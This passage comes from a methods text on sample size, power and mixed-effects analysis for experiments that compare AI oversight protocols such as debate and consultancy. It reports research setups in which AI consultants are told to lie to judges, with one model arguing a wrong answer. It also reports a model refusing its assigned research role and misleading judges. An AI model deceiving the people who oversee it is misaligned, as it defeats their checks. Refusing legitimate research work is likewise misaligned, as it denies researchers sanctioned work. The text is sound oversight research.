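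With 20 judges and 47 questions, there are 470 verdicts per protocol. This is about the size of Khan and colleagues' main test, though they divided their verdicts among four protocols. The variance of the difference is

2 × (0.002 ÷ 20 + 0.010 ÷ 47 + 0.130 ÷ 470) = 0.00118,

and its square root, the standard error, is 3.4 points.

Power is the chance that an experiment gives a statistically significant result when there is a real difference. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors from zero.

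| Design | Verdicts | Standard error | Difference detectable with 80% power | Power if the true difference is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 judges, 47 questions | 940 | 3.4 points | 9.6 points | 31% |
| The same, if all verdicts were independent | 940 | 2.6 points | 7.3 points | 48% |
| 40 judges, 47 questions | 1,880 | 2.8 points | 7.9 points | 42% |
| 20 judges, 94 questions | 1,880 | 2.6 points | 7.4 points | 48% |
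| Unlimited judges, 47 questions | Unlimited | 2.1 points | 5.8 points | 68% |

Doubling the questions helps more than doubling the judges here because the protocol-by-question component is five times as large as the protocol-by-judge component, while there are only about twice as many questions as judges. With 47 judges and 20 questions instead, the same 940 verdicts would give a standard error of 4.0 points. For a fixed number of verdicts, the best ratio of questions to judges equals the ratio of their components, in this case five to one. But 14 judges and 67 questions would do hardly any better than 20 and 47, so the ratio doesn't need to be exact.

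A judge also doesn't have to decide every question. If the experimenters have 94 questions and give each judge 47 of them, the number of verdicts stays at 940 and the standard error falls to 3.1 points. With 470 questions, each judged once under debate and once under consultancy by two different people, the standard error falls to 2.8 points. That is as good as hiring 20 more judges, provided the experimenters can write that many questions without lowering their quality. However, they can no longer estimate σ²PQ separately, because no question gets two verdicts under the same protocol.

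Power calculations require a guess about the true difference, which Mulder avoids by planning for the width of the confidence interval instead. With 20 judges and 47 questions, the 95% interval should extend about 7.1 points on either side of the measured difference. But the standard error is an estimate, so roughly half of such experiments would end up with a wider interval. Mulder therefore plans for a width that the experiment has a high chance of achieving, such as 80%, which here means 7.8 points on either side. Reducing the expected 7.1 points to 5 with 20 judges would take about 115 questions.

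### Adding debaters

Suppose the experimenters want a conclusion about debater models in general. They sample three models, and each argues a third of the debates and a third of the consultancies. If the protocol-by-debater component is 0.001, it adds 2 × 0.001 ÷ 3 = 0.00067 to the variance. This raises the standard error from 3.4 to 4.3 points, even though the component is half as large as the one for judges.

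Multiplying by 2.8 gives a detectable difference of 12 points, which is too low. Three debaters give a poor estimate of how much debaters in general vary, so a result has to be further from zero to count as significant. A standard correction for this, the Satterthwaite approximation, raises the detectable difference to about 16 points. With six debaters it would be about 12. An experiment with three debater models will therefore usually be more useful if the experimenters treat the models as fixed and report a result for each.

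The same problem affects negative results. Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy using two pairings of models. GPT-5-mini argued and GPT-5-nano judged in one, while Qwen3-8B argued and Qwen3-4B judged in the other. Debate did not meaningfully improve accuracy in either. If the components were as in the example, two debaters and two judges would leave a standard error of 5.5 points however many questions the study used, so the result would be compatible with a sizeable average gain across other models.

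### Why power can have a ceiling

With only 47 questions, the illustrative experiment can't have more than 68% power to detect a 5-point difference, however many judges it uses. Westfall, Kenny and Judd showed in 2014 that in experiments where a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli, adding people raises power only towards a maximum that depends on the stimuli and can be low. With unlimited judges, the experimenters would know exactly how much debate helps on these 47 questions, but not how much it helps on others.

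Judd and colleagues illustrate the ceiling on power with a design in which each stimulus appears in only one condition and the true effect is half a standard deviation. According to their formula, if differences between stimuli make up 30% of the total variance, power can't exceed about 70% with 32 stimuli or about 20% with eight. If they make up 10%, the limits are about 99% with 32 stimuli and just under 50% with eight.

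Adding judges can make the comparison more precise when every question appears under both protocols, because question difficulty then cancels. If difficulty accounts for 0.012 of the variance in the illustrative experiment, unlimited judges would leave a standard error of 3.1 points when debate and consultancy each have their own 47 questions, compared with 2.1 points when they share the same 47.

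The number of judges sets a similar ceiling, as the earlier example with five judges showed.

### When more questions stop helping

The limit that Anand calculated for the reliability of one judge's scores with unlimited questions is

σ²S ÷ (σ²S + σ²SJ)

where σ²S is the variance between systems and σ²SJ is the system-by-judge interaction, which more questions can't reduce.

The number of questions needed rises steeply as the target reliability approaches the limit. When Anand used MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, one judge needed 77 questions to reach a reliability of 0.75, while two judges needed about 30. To reach 0.80, one judge would have needed 860 questions according to one analysis. According to a second analysis, restricted to systems, questions and judges that allowed a fair comparison with other instructions, no number would have been enough. The results differ this much because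 the two analyses put the limit for one judge at 0.804 and 0.798, just above and just below the target.

Anand also calculated the smallest difference between two systems that one judge could detect on MT-Bench, using a simpler set of scoring instructions. On a scale from 0 to 5, it was 0.63 points with 30 questions and 0.54 with the benchmark's full 80. The 17 published improvements Anand found on MT-Bench were all smaller than 0.54, with a median of 0.17. Anand set the threshold at 1.96 standard errors, so an experiment would miss a true difference of exactly that size half the time. For 80% power, the threshold with 80 questions would rise to about 0.77.

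Changing how the judges scored the answers helped more than adding questions. Using MT-Bench's own instructions, with a wider scale and some reference answers, cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. One judge was enough when the judges picked the better of two answers, because the system-by-judge interaction nearly disappeared. The smallest detectable difference in win rate was still 19 percentage points with 30 questions and 10 points with 500. Of 53 published win-rate gains, 37 were smaller than the smallest detectable difference for their benchmark's usual size.

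A debate judge also chooses between two answers, so σ²PJ may be small and the number of questions may be the main constraint. But this is a guess, because Anand's judges compared AI systems rather than protocols.

### What extra calls to LLM judges buy

Repeating a judgment with an LLM judge is cheap, but it is usually a poor use of money. Messing projected the standard error and cost of 360 possible designs for the safety test described earlier. In the baseline design, one judge classified each of 141 responses once, using one wording of the instructions. Using three judges and three wordings would cost nine times as much and reduce the standard error by 49%. The full design, with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats, would cost 120 times as much as the baseline but reduce the standard error by only another 3%.

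Doubling the number of responses would have reduced the variance by 39%, while using one judge instead of three would have more than doubled it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Messing halved the estimation error at the same cost by adding more questions first and then more wordings, instead of repeats. These projections are for a single average. In a comparison of protocols, part of the disagreement between judges would cancel out, so extra judges would probably help less.

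*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through a similar design study. Three LLMs score 120 short texts by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. The data are simulated, so the figures illustrate the method and do not describe real models.

| Wordings × models × runs | Scores per text | Reliability for ranking texts |
|---|---|---|
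| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Four scores per text from two wordings and two models do better than five from one wording and one model. A researcher who compared only repeated runs would miss the problem with using a single wording and model, because runs of the same combination agreed almost perfectly (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94).

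Having an LLM judge read the same transcript again is a debate experiment's equivalent of an extra run. Suppose chance in the judge's decision accounts for 0.03 of the 0.130 remainder. Five readings of every transcript would then reduce the standard error in the illustrative experiment from 3.4 to 3.3 points. In almost any realistic case, it would be better to spend the money on new questions.

### Running a pilot

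All these calculations need variance components, and the obvious way to estimate them is to run a pilot. The pilot should use both protocols, with the same kind of judges as the full experiment and questions from the same source. Messing recommends at least 30 items, three wordings and five repeats for LLM judges, or 450 calls, with at least two judges on some of the items. To test whether a pilot this small is enough, Messing used 30 of the 150 items in a study of political ideology to predict the variance of the full design. The prediction was within 6% when judges compared pairs of responses, but 26% too low when they rated single responses, because some small components were estimated as zero. In both cases the pilot correctly identified the largest sources of variance. However, the 30 items came from the full dataset, so a pilot with different items or on a different day could do worse.

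Variance components estimated for one model can also be badly wrong for another. In Messing's simulations, applying a strong model's components to a cheaper one gave errors of 55% to 59% in the projected variance, and the reverse gave errors of 127% to 154%. But the recommendation about what to add was wrong only 9% to 13% of the time. A pilot with a cheap judge can therefore help decide whether to add judges or questions, but it isn't a good basis for setting the final numbers.

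Technical faults can ruin a pilot without anyone noticing. Anand's calls went through a service that reused stored responses, so 99.8% of the repeats were initially exact copies and the judges appeared perfectly consistent. Some judges also returned empty answers because their output limit left no room for their reasoning. Experimenters should record an identifier for every response and count the empty ones.

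Even a sound pilot gives imprecise estimates of the variance components, especially for factors with few members. Estimates for interactions can be more precise. In Kishore's example, the 95% confidence interval for the variance between the three models ran from 0.020 to 4.136, while the interval for the interaction between texts and models, which was based on 120 texts, ran only from 0.126 to 0.191. The protocol-by-judge component doesn't have this advantage, because with only two protocols each judge provides a single comparison between them.

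Suppose a pilot uses the rotated design with ten judges and 40 questions, giving 400 verdicts, and the true components are those of the illustrative experiment. The standard error would be about 0.009 for the estimate of σ²PQ, whose true value is 0.010, and about 0.004 for the estimate of σ²PJ, whose true value is 0.002. The experimenters couldn't distinguish either component from zero or from twice its true value.

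They should therefore repeat the design study with larger variance components that the pilot doesn't rule out. If σ²PJ were 0.006 and σ²PQ were 0.020, the standard error with 20 judges and 47 questions would be 4.5 points instead of 3.4, and the detectable difference would be nearly 13 points. If they can't afford an experiment large enough to be useful under those values, they can start with the smaller one and re-estimate the components partway through, without looking at which protocol is ahead.

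### Two pilots with 20 verdicts each

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports the results of two pilots at New York University, which tested whether people who can't program could judge debates about code. The judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the output the function would produce. Each pilot had four questions and five judges, all of whom had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. Every judge decided two questions under debate and two under consultancy.

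| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Debater and consultant | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Questions | Easier | Harder |
| Correct verdicts under debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts under consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average probability given to the right answer, honest consultant | 84% | 66% |
| Average probability given to the right answer, lying consultant | 80% | 88% |

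The pilots were large enough to show that the set-up didn't work. The researchers wanted to test protocols against an AI system that could exploit a judge's ignorance, so they needed consultants who could lie well. GPT-4-Turbo defended one wrong output by arguing that the code's condition was metaphorical. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and it sometimes switched to the correct answer on easy questions. The honest debaters also made many mistakes on harder questions. The judges had a search engine but hardly used it. The researchers dropped the project in this form, but they did not treat the results as evidence against debate.

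The published averages support this diagnosis, but they rest on very few lies. They fit the overall averages only if five of the ten consultants lied in the first pilot and two in the second. All seven lies must have failed, because every consultancy verdict in the first pilot was correct, and two verdicts that average 88% must each be at least 75%. If lies had worked 40% of the time, as they did for the human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the chance of seven failures in a row would have been about 3%.

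The pilots can't show which protocol is better. Under the illustrative components, a design with five judges, four questions and ten verdicts per protocol estimates the difference between protocols with a standard error of 18 points, so the true difference would have to be about 50 points for us to have a reasonable chance of detecting it. Consultancy was ahead by 20 points in the first pilot and 10 in the second. Even if we pool the two pilots and treat all the verdicts as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 7-point lead for debate to a 37-point lead for consultancy.

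They also can't show whether debate does worse on particular kinds of question. Both mistakes in the first pilot's debates were on the same question, about a function that appears to convert a number to another base. Given the number 8 and the base 3, the function outputs 222, because it subtracts the base where it should divide by it. The wrong answer was 22, which is 8 in base 3. A debater could plausibly mislead judges more easily on this question, and no judge made this mistake under consultancy, which suggests a protocol-by-question interaction. But if the ten debates were spread as evenly as possible over the four questions, two random mistakes would fall on the same question about 18% of the time.

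### Simulating power for right-or-wrong verdicts

The variance formula relies on the linear model, which is only an approximation for right-or-wrong verdicts. Experimenters can check the result by simulating the whole experiment many times, analysing each simulated dataset as they plan to analyse the real one, and counting how often the difference is significant. This R code does so for the rotated design:

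```
library(lme4)

one_experiment <- function(judges = 20, questions = 47, gain = 0.8) {
  d <- expand.grid(judge = factor(1:judges), question = factor(1:questions))
  shuffled <- sample(questions)
  debate <- (as.integer(d$judge) + shuffled[d$question]) %% 2
  d$protocol <- debate - 0.5
  d$pj <- interaction(debate, d$judge)
  d$pq <- interaction(debate, d$question)
  effect <- function(f, sd) rnorm(nlevels(f), 0, sd)[f]
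  logit <- 1.8 + gain * d$protocol +
    effect(d$judge, 0.6) + effect(d$question, 0.9) +
    effect(d$pj, 0.35) + effect(d$pq, 0.8)
  d$correct <- rbinom(nrow(d), 1, plogis(logit))
  fit <- glmer(correct ~ protocol + (1 | judge) + (1 | question) +
                 (1 | pj) + (1 | pq), data = d, family = binomial)
  coef(summary(fit))["protocol", "Pr(>|z|)"] < 0.05
}

mean(replicate(500, one_experiment()))
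```

The function assigns half of each judge's questions to debate, draws random effects on the logit scale, turns the total into a probability of a correct verdict and fits the logistic model. The last line gives the power. The numbers in the code roughly match the illustrative components, with accuracies of about 75% and 85% under the two protocols. The function is worth running with `gain = 0` first to check the planned test. If well over 5% of the results are then significant, the test is unreliable and its power means little. The workshop notes *Power Analyses* cover simulations in R for other designs, including Latin squares.

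Formulas and simulations don't always give the same estimate of power. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) used data from about 1,000 people who each responded to 420 words. People responded 16 milliseconds faster when they saw a related word first. For an experiment with 40 people and 40 words, the formula gives a power of about 50%, but their simulations gave 41%. They think the formula is sensitive to small variance components, which are hard to estimate when the data are noisy.

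Brysbaert and Stevens recommend an R package called simr, which simulates new data from a model fitted to a pilot. By default, it sets the true difference to the pilot's estimate. For the first New York University pilot, that would mean planning an experiment to detect a 20-point advantage for consultancy. Experimenters should instead use the smallest difference that would matter to them.

Standardized effect sizes from earlier papers can mislead in a similar way. When Brysbaert and Stevens averaged each person's responses before calculating the effect size, it rose from 0.19 with 20 words to 0.87 with all 420, because averaging over more words removes more noise. An effect size calculated from judges' average accuracies therefore applies only to experiments with about the same number of questions per judge.

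Variance components need care too, because programs define them differently. The term `(1 | protocol:judge)` in lme4 gives σ²PJ, which is 0.002 in the example. If the model instead gives each judge a separate slope for the protocol, the slope variance is 0.004 when the protocols are coded 0 and 1, and 0.001 when they are coded −1 and 1. Judd and colleagues' online power calculator uses the −1 and 1 coding, so entering the 0-and-1 figure would overstate this source of variance fourfold.

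## Testing whether one protocol beats another

Before collecting verdicts, experimenters should write down which two protocols they will compare, which outcome and statistical model they will use, and which verdicts they will exclude. Otherwise they can try several reasonable analyses and report the one that comes out significant.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues registered their analysis for *Confirmation Bias* (2026) in advance, and their results show why this matters. They had 106 people judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw each answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to check. In the main tests, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of three outcomes. But participants were recruited in two waves, and in the first wave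 alone the suggestions made people significantly worse on all three outcomes (p = 0.018 to 0.029). The second wave showed no such effect. Without a registered plan, the researchers could have stopped after the first wave and reported that the suggestions do harm.

### Fitting the model and reporting the difference

The main analysis is the mixed-effects model described earlier. It must include an interaction between protocol and each factor the conclusion should generalize over, including judges and questions.

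Experimenters should report the difference in percentage points with its confidence interval. They should also report how much the difference varies across judges and questions, which a developer choosing a protocol for one judge model would want to know. In the previous section's illustrative experiment, the gain from debate had a standard deviation of about 6 points across judges and 14 across questions. If the average gain were 5 points and the gains were normally distributed, debate would help about 79% of judges but only 64% of questions.

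The last step is to refit the model without each judge in turn, and then without each topic. In the earlier example with five LLM judges, whose gains from debate were 11, 8, 6, 3 and −3 points, the average gain of 5 points falls to 3.5 without the first judge and rises to 7 without the last. The 95% confidence interval for judges in general includes zero with all five judges, but runs from 1.6 to 12.4 without the last. These refits show how much the result depends on one judge, but they don't justify dropping that judge.

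### False positives from omitted interactions

Judd and colleagues warn that psychologists often ignore a second random factor or average over it, and so report effects that may not recur with other stimuli. In a debate experiment, the same mistake is to leave out an interaction with the protocol. The table shows roughly how this omission would affect the illustrative experiment, with 47 questions and no true difference between the protocols. A correct test would give a false positive 5% of the time.

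| Interactions in the model | Standard error with 20 judges | False positives with 20 judges | False positives with 200 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol with judge and with question | 3.4 points | 5% | 5% |
| Protocol with question only | 3.1 points | 7% | 5% |
| Protocol with judge only | 2.8 points | 11% | 44% |
| Neither | 2.4 points | 17% | 50% |

All four models include the main effects of judges and questions, but these don't help because they cancel in the comparison. Adding judges makes the bottom two rows worse, because the standard error keeps shrinking while the error from having only 47 questions stays the same. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), the false positive rate can approach 100% as the number of participants grows.

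Running a t-test on each judge's average accuracy under each protocol doesn't solve the problem, because averaging removes the variation between questions. In simulations for *Data aggregation can lead to biased inferences in Bayesian linear mixed models* (2022), such averaging produced more false positives when the effect varied more between items.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, simulated experiments with a rotated design, in which every participant and every item appeared under both conditions but no participant saw the same item under both. Models without the interactions gave false positives 44% of the time with 12 items and 50% with 24. With the interactions, the rate was about 6%. The simpler models were also slightly worse at detecting real effects once the significance threshold was strict enough to bring false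 positives down to 5%. With 24 items, their power was then 53%, compared with 59% for the full models. Before that correction, the figures were 94% and 61%.

In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, for example, one outcome was how much participants' confidence in the right answer rose, on the logit scale. It rose by 1.00 in the group with suggestions and by 1.17 in the other group, and a t-test gave p = 0.09. A secondary analysis with a mixed-effects model found nearly the same difference, 0.16, but with p = 0.010. The model let participants differ in their overall confidence but not in how much they gained. Its standard error was 0.060, compared with about 0.094 in the t-test. If the larger standard error is right, a test at the 5% level using the smaller one would give a false positive about one time in five.

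### Whether to fit every interaction

Barr and colleagues recommend including every random effect that the design allows. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues object in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) that this sacrifices power when the data can't support so many terms. They simulated 50 people responding to 20 items under two conditions, and made the interactions so small that they were barely detectable. They started from the full model and removed one term at a time until the fit became significantly worse, with a threshold of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.05 to avoid removing terms too readily. When the true interactions were zero, the more complex models had less power. The researchers conclude that selecting terms this way raises power without adding false positives.

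Barr and colleagues had tested similar procedures and found only a small gain in power. The procedures tended to remove interactions that were small but not zero, which made false positives more common. The disagreement is therefore partly about how likely a real interaction is to go undetected, and how much harm that does.

As the previous section showed, a pilot with ten judges and 400 verdicts can't distinguish a realistic protocol-by-judge component from zero. In debate experiments, a selection procedure would therefore usually drop the term whether or not judges differ, and the resulting interval would apply only to the judges used. It seems safer to keep the interactions of protocol with judge and question in the main test and simplify elsewhere. Barr and colleagues found, for example, that leaving out the correlations between random effects did almost no harm. Experimenters with a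 small budget can report a model without one of the interactions as a second analysis. If only this reduced model gives a significant result, they should limit their claim to the judges or questions in the experiment, depending on which interaction they removed.

### How radiologists compare imaging methods

Radiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. To compare two imaging methods, several radiologists (readers) examine images of the same patients (cases) taken with both methods, and a biopsy or later follow-up shows who had the disease. Readers correspond to judges, cases to questions and imaging methods to protocols.

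The usual outcome is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen patient with the disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC belongs to a whole set of cases, so there is no score for each case to put into a mixed-effects model. Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz solved this in 1992 by recalculating the AUC without each case in turn. If A is the AUC with all n cases and A₋ₖ is the AUC without case k, that case gets the score

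n × A − (n − 1) × A₋ₖ.

They then analysed these scores with readers and cases as random factors. For plain accuracy, the formula returns the original verdicts, so their method is the same as an ordinary analysis of variance on right-or-wrong verdicts. For example, if a judge is right on 30 of 40 questions, leaving out one correct verdict gives 29 out of 39, and the formula gives 30 − 29 = 1, the score for a correct verdict.

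Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette proposed an alternative in 1995 that works directly with each reader's AUC, or each judge's accuracy, under each method. For two protocols, the squared standard error of the average gain is

S² ÷ judges + C,

where S² is the variance of the judges' gains and C is the covariance between two judges' gains that arises because they decided the same questions. If a question set happens to suit debate, every judge's gain will be too high, and C allows for this.

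In the example with five LLM judges, each judge had its own questions, so C was zero and the squared standard error was 28.5 ÷ 5 = 5.7. If the judges had instead shared one set of 200 questions and produced the same gains, the protocol-by-question component from the illustrative experiment would make C equal to 1 squared percentage point, and the standard error would rise from 2.4 to 2.6 points. With Stephen Hillis's later correction to the degrees of freedom, the 95% interval would run from about −1.5 to 11.5 points.

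The method suits debate experiments in which a few LLM judges all decide the same questions. It needs only one accuracy for each judge and protocol, plus an estimate of C from the individual verdicts. But it does not account for variation between debaters, so the result applies only to the debater models in the experiment. The design is also harder to copy with human judges. Radiologists can look at the same case again after a few weeks, when they have probably forgotten it, but a judge is more likely to remember a story and the arguments about it.

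### Debate and consultancy with human judges

Carro and colleagues had 92 people read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about a scientific claim, and 80 others question a single consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = .028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy (p = 1.0). Each p-value is for the change in accuracy under one protocol, so the two together don't establish that debate beat consultancy. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, its accuracy fell by 7.8 points under consultancy (p = .041) and by 6.3 points under debate (p = .068). Only the first decline was significant, although the two were almost the same size.

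The published figures allow three direct comparisons for the human judges. The intervals below treat all participants as independent.

| Outcome | Debate's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 8.9 points | −6.0 to 23.8 |
| Change in accuracy | 18.8 points | 1.6 to 36.0 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for the first verdict | 13.8 points | 0.3 to 27.2 |

The estimates differ because the consultancy group started ten points ahead, with more people who held correct general beliefs about their topic (60%, against 51% in the debate group). The adjusted comparison gives equal weight to people who started right and people who started wrong. It is probably the best of the three because it removes most of that initial gap, but researchers should choose it before seeing the data.

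In the adjusted comparison, debate led because it misled 11% of the people who had started with the right answer, while consultancy misled 44%. Consultancy corrected slightly more of those who had started with the wrong answer, 41% compared with 35% under debate.

All three intervals are probably too narrow, because the questions came from only ten topics. Carro and colleagues planned their sample size with a standard calculation in which participants are the only source of random variation. The calculation gave a minimum of 200 people, or 40 for each of five protocols, to detect a medium-sized interaction between protocol and prior belief. For a simple comparison of final accuracy, 40 people per protocol would have given 80% power only if the true difference were about 31 points. With the 92 and 80 people they ended up with, the difference would have to be about 21 points. The small number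 of topics limits how much recruiting more people could have increased power.

In their experiments with single LLM judges, Carro and colleagues checked whether verdicts on the same topic resembled each other. The correlation was at most 0.04, so they used tests that treat verdicts as independent. But with about 20 verdicts per topic, a correlation of 0.04 increases the variance of an average by 19 × 0.04, or 76%, which could move a p-value from just below 0.05 to well above it. The uncertainty in a comparison of protocols depends on how much the difference between them varies by topic, and that variation could be larger or smaller than this correlation suggests.

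Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several people. Weighting votes by confidence in groups of three gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%. There were only 72 groups, formed afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so the lead of 7.7 points over single judges could easily be chance. In the condition where people discussed their verdicts after the debate, accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. LLM judges who had to reach a consensus did worse, falling from 49.0% before the discussion to 44.0% after it (p = .022). Panels of seven judges drawn from five different LLMs improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model did not improve. The mixed panels were also given more varied personas, so the gain may not be due to using different models.

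### When the average hides opposite effects

Carro and colleagues had five proprietary LLMs judge debates without giving the judges any prior beliefs, and measured how accuracy changed from before to after the debate.

| Judge | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 |
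| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |

The average change across judges is almost zero. Without Claude Sonnet 4 it would be +1.6 points, and without GPT-5.2 it would be −1.3. An experiment with only one of these judges could have found that debate helps, hurts or does nothing, depending on the judge. Only the increase for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant.

Opposite effects also cancelled within a single model. In another experiment, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a correct or an incorrect general belief about each topic. Judges with correct beliefs did 18 points better under debate, and judges with incorrect beliefs did 13 points better under consultancy, so final accuracy overall was similar, at 51% under debate and 48% under consultancy. Debate pushed judges further towards the belief they started with, while consultancy pulled them away from it.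 Interactions like these are worth registering in advance, since anyone who splits the data in enough ways will eventually find one.

Kenton and colleagues reported in 2024 that results depend on the task and the judge. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks and used models that are now outdated, with Gemini 1.5 Pro arguing and four models of equal or lower strength judging. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. If each task had been an independent coin toss, that would happen once in 512 tries, so the result seems to hold for more than one kind of question. Debate's lead over the judge answering alone was much less consistent. But 128 questions are too few to tell whether a small lead on a single task is real. If verdicts under the two protocols differed on 30% of questions, the true difference in accuracy would have to be about 14 percentage points for a test to have an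 80% chance of detecting it.

The advisers also matter. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compares debate with its consensus-seeking protocol on questions that exactly one of the two advisers got right at first. The consensus-seeking protocol was more accurate than debate in 10 of 12 conditions, and in eight of those 10 the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Its average accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 49.2% for debate.

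The 12 conditions amount to far fewer than 12 independent confirmations, because they combine the same two pairs of advisers, three benchmarks and two judges. The judges also had little to decide under the new protocol. The advisers nearly always reached a consensus, which GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 out of 607 times. As a result, the two judges' accuracies never differed by more than 3.7 points on the same benchmark with the same advisers, compared with up to 22 points under debate. This would explain why the new protocol's advantage was largest with weak judges, which lose little by accepting a consensus but may be unable to follow a debate.

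The average lead over debate was 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking as advisers, and 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. This is good evidence of a lead with the first pair, but two pairs are too few for a conclusion about advisers in general, because an interval based on these two averages would include almost every possible difference.

### Precision and fairness

A larger sample makes a comparison more precise but doesn't correct a bias towards one protocol. Suppose two protocols are equally good, but the way the experimenters set up consultancy lowers its score by 5 points. The illustrative experiment with 20 judges and 47 questions would show a significant difference 31% of the time. With ten times as many judges and questions, it would show one almost every time.

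The most important example is the consultant's assigned error rate of 50%, because in practice people consult AI systems that are usually right. Suppose the human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment had been right 90% of the time, and judges had still accepted 88% of honest answers and 40% of dishonest ones. Accuracy would then have been 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% = 85% instead of 74%, slightly higher than the 84% under debate. Judges who knew the consultants were usually right would probably trust them more, which would make judges more accurate when the consultant was right but less accurate when the consultant was wrong.

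Radiologists face a similar problem, because their studies usually include a far higher proportion of patients with disease than a clinic would see. This is one reason they use the AUC, which doesn't depend directly on how common the disease is. In a consultancy experiment, the AUC would be the probability that a judge has more confidence in a randomly chosen honest consultant's answer than in a randomly chosen dishonest one's.

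Another solution is to let the consultant choose its own answer, which is called open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues found that LLM judges were equally convinced by such a consultant whether its answer was right or wrong. In the corresponding version of debate, where one debater chooses its answer and an opponent argues against it, judges were slightly less likely to accept correct answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones. Which protocol is more accurate depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right 90% of the time, debate's improvement on wrong answers has to be nine times as large as its loss on correct ones for the two protocols to be equally accurate. Debate might still be preferable if accepting wrong answers is especially harmful.

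Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a baseline. They know of no published experiment with human judges in which another protocol beat it when the consultant was a leading model. Their participants were right 73% of the time with suggestions and 74% without, while accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have made them right 75% of the time. After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

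A similar check weakens the case for disagreement resolution. Accuracy under that protocol was 62.1%, but always trusting the stronger adviser would have given 64.6%. Debate's accuracy of 49.2% is no better than choosing between the two advisers' answers at random. A judge may not know which adviser is stronger, but a protocol that needs many rounds of discussion should at least beat these simple rules.

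Protocols can also differ in how much the judge gets to read. In the debates by Carro and colleagues, two debaters each had three turns of up to 100 words, whereas a consultant had three turns alone. Some of debate's advantage could therefore come from the extra arguments, or from the judge seeing the case for both answers, rather than from the debaters' replies to each other. The study of disagreement resolution controlled for this by having both advisers write five rounds of arguments without seeing each other's. Judges in this control were right 57.0% of the time. Accuracy was about 5 points higher with collaboration and about 8 points lower with debate.

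Judges' prior knowledge can make a protocol look effective when it provides no real oversight. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people whose final answer was right had talked to the model for fewer turns on average (4.5) than people whose final answer was wrong (5.6), and accuracy was highest when people had not talked to it at all. This suggests that many people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

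Such a strategy can beat both partners without anyone checking the model's reasoning. Suppose a model is right on 70% of four-choice questions, and a person knows the answer to 30% of them and guesses on the rest. The person alone would be right 47.5% of the time. If the person used the model's answer instead of guessing, the pair would be right 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79% of the time. The gain over the model comes only from questions the person could already answer, so it would disappear once the model knew those answers too. The pattern was absent on QuALITY, a test about long stories that people had no time to read in full. They rarely knew an answer themselves, so the strategy would not have worked there.

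Finally, the judges may differ between protocols or be treated differently. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges had more practice with debate. Carro and colleagues paid judges an average of £16.93 an hour for reading debates and £11.48 for consultancies, because they adjusted the pay as the study went on. The difference in pay may not have affected the results, but experimenters can avoid the question by running both protocols over the same period, with the same pay and training, and assigning judges to them at random.

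### Criteria for a trustworthy comparison

These cases suggest what to look for in a report that one protocol beats another:

- The researchers chose the main test before seeing the data. Recchia and colleagues could otherwise have reported a harmful effect from their first wave.
- They tested the difference between the protocols directly. Carro and colleagues' human judges improved significantly under debate and not under consultancy, but their final accuracies were compatible with no difference.
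- The standard error allows for every factor that the conclusion covers. Two pairs of advisers can't support a claim about advisers in general, as the disagreement-resolution study shows.
- The report gives separate results for judges, tasks and topics, and the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. Among Carro and colleagues' five LLM judges, dropping a single judge changed the direction of the average effect.
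- The better protocol also beats the judge answering alone. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, debate beat consultancy on every task but often had little or no advantage over an unaided judge.
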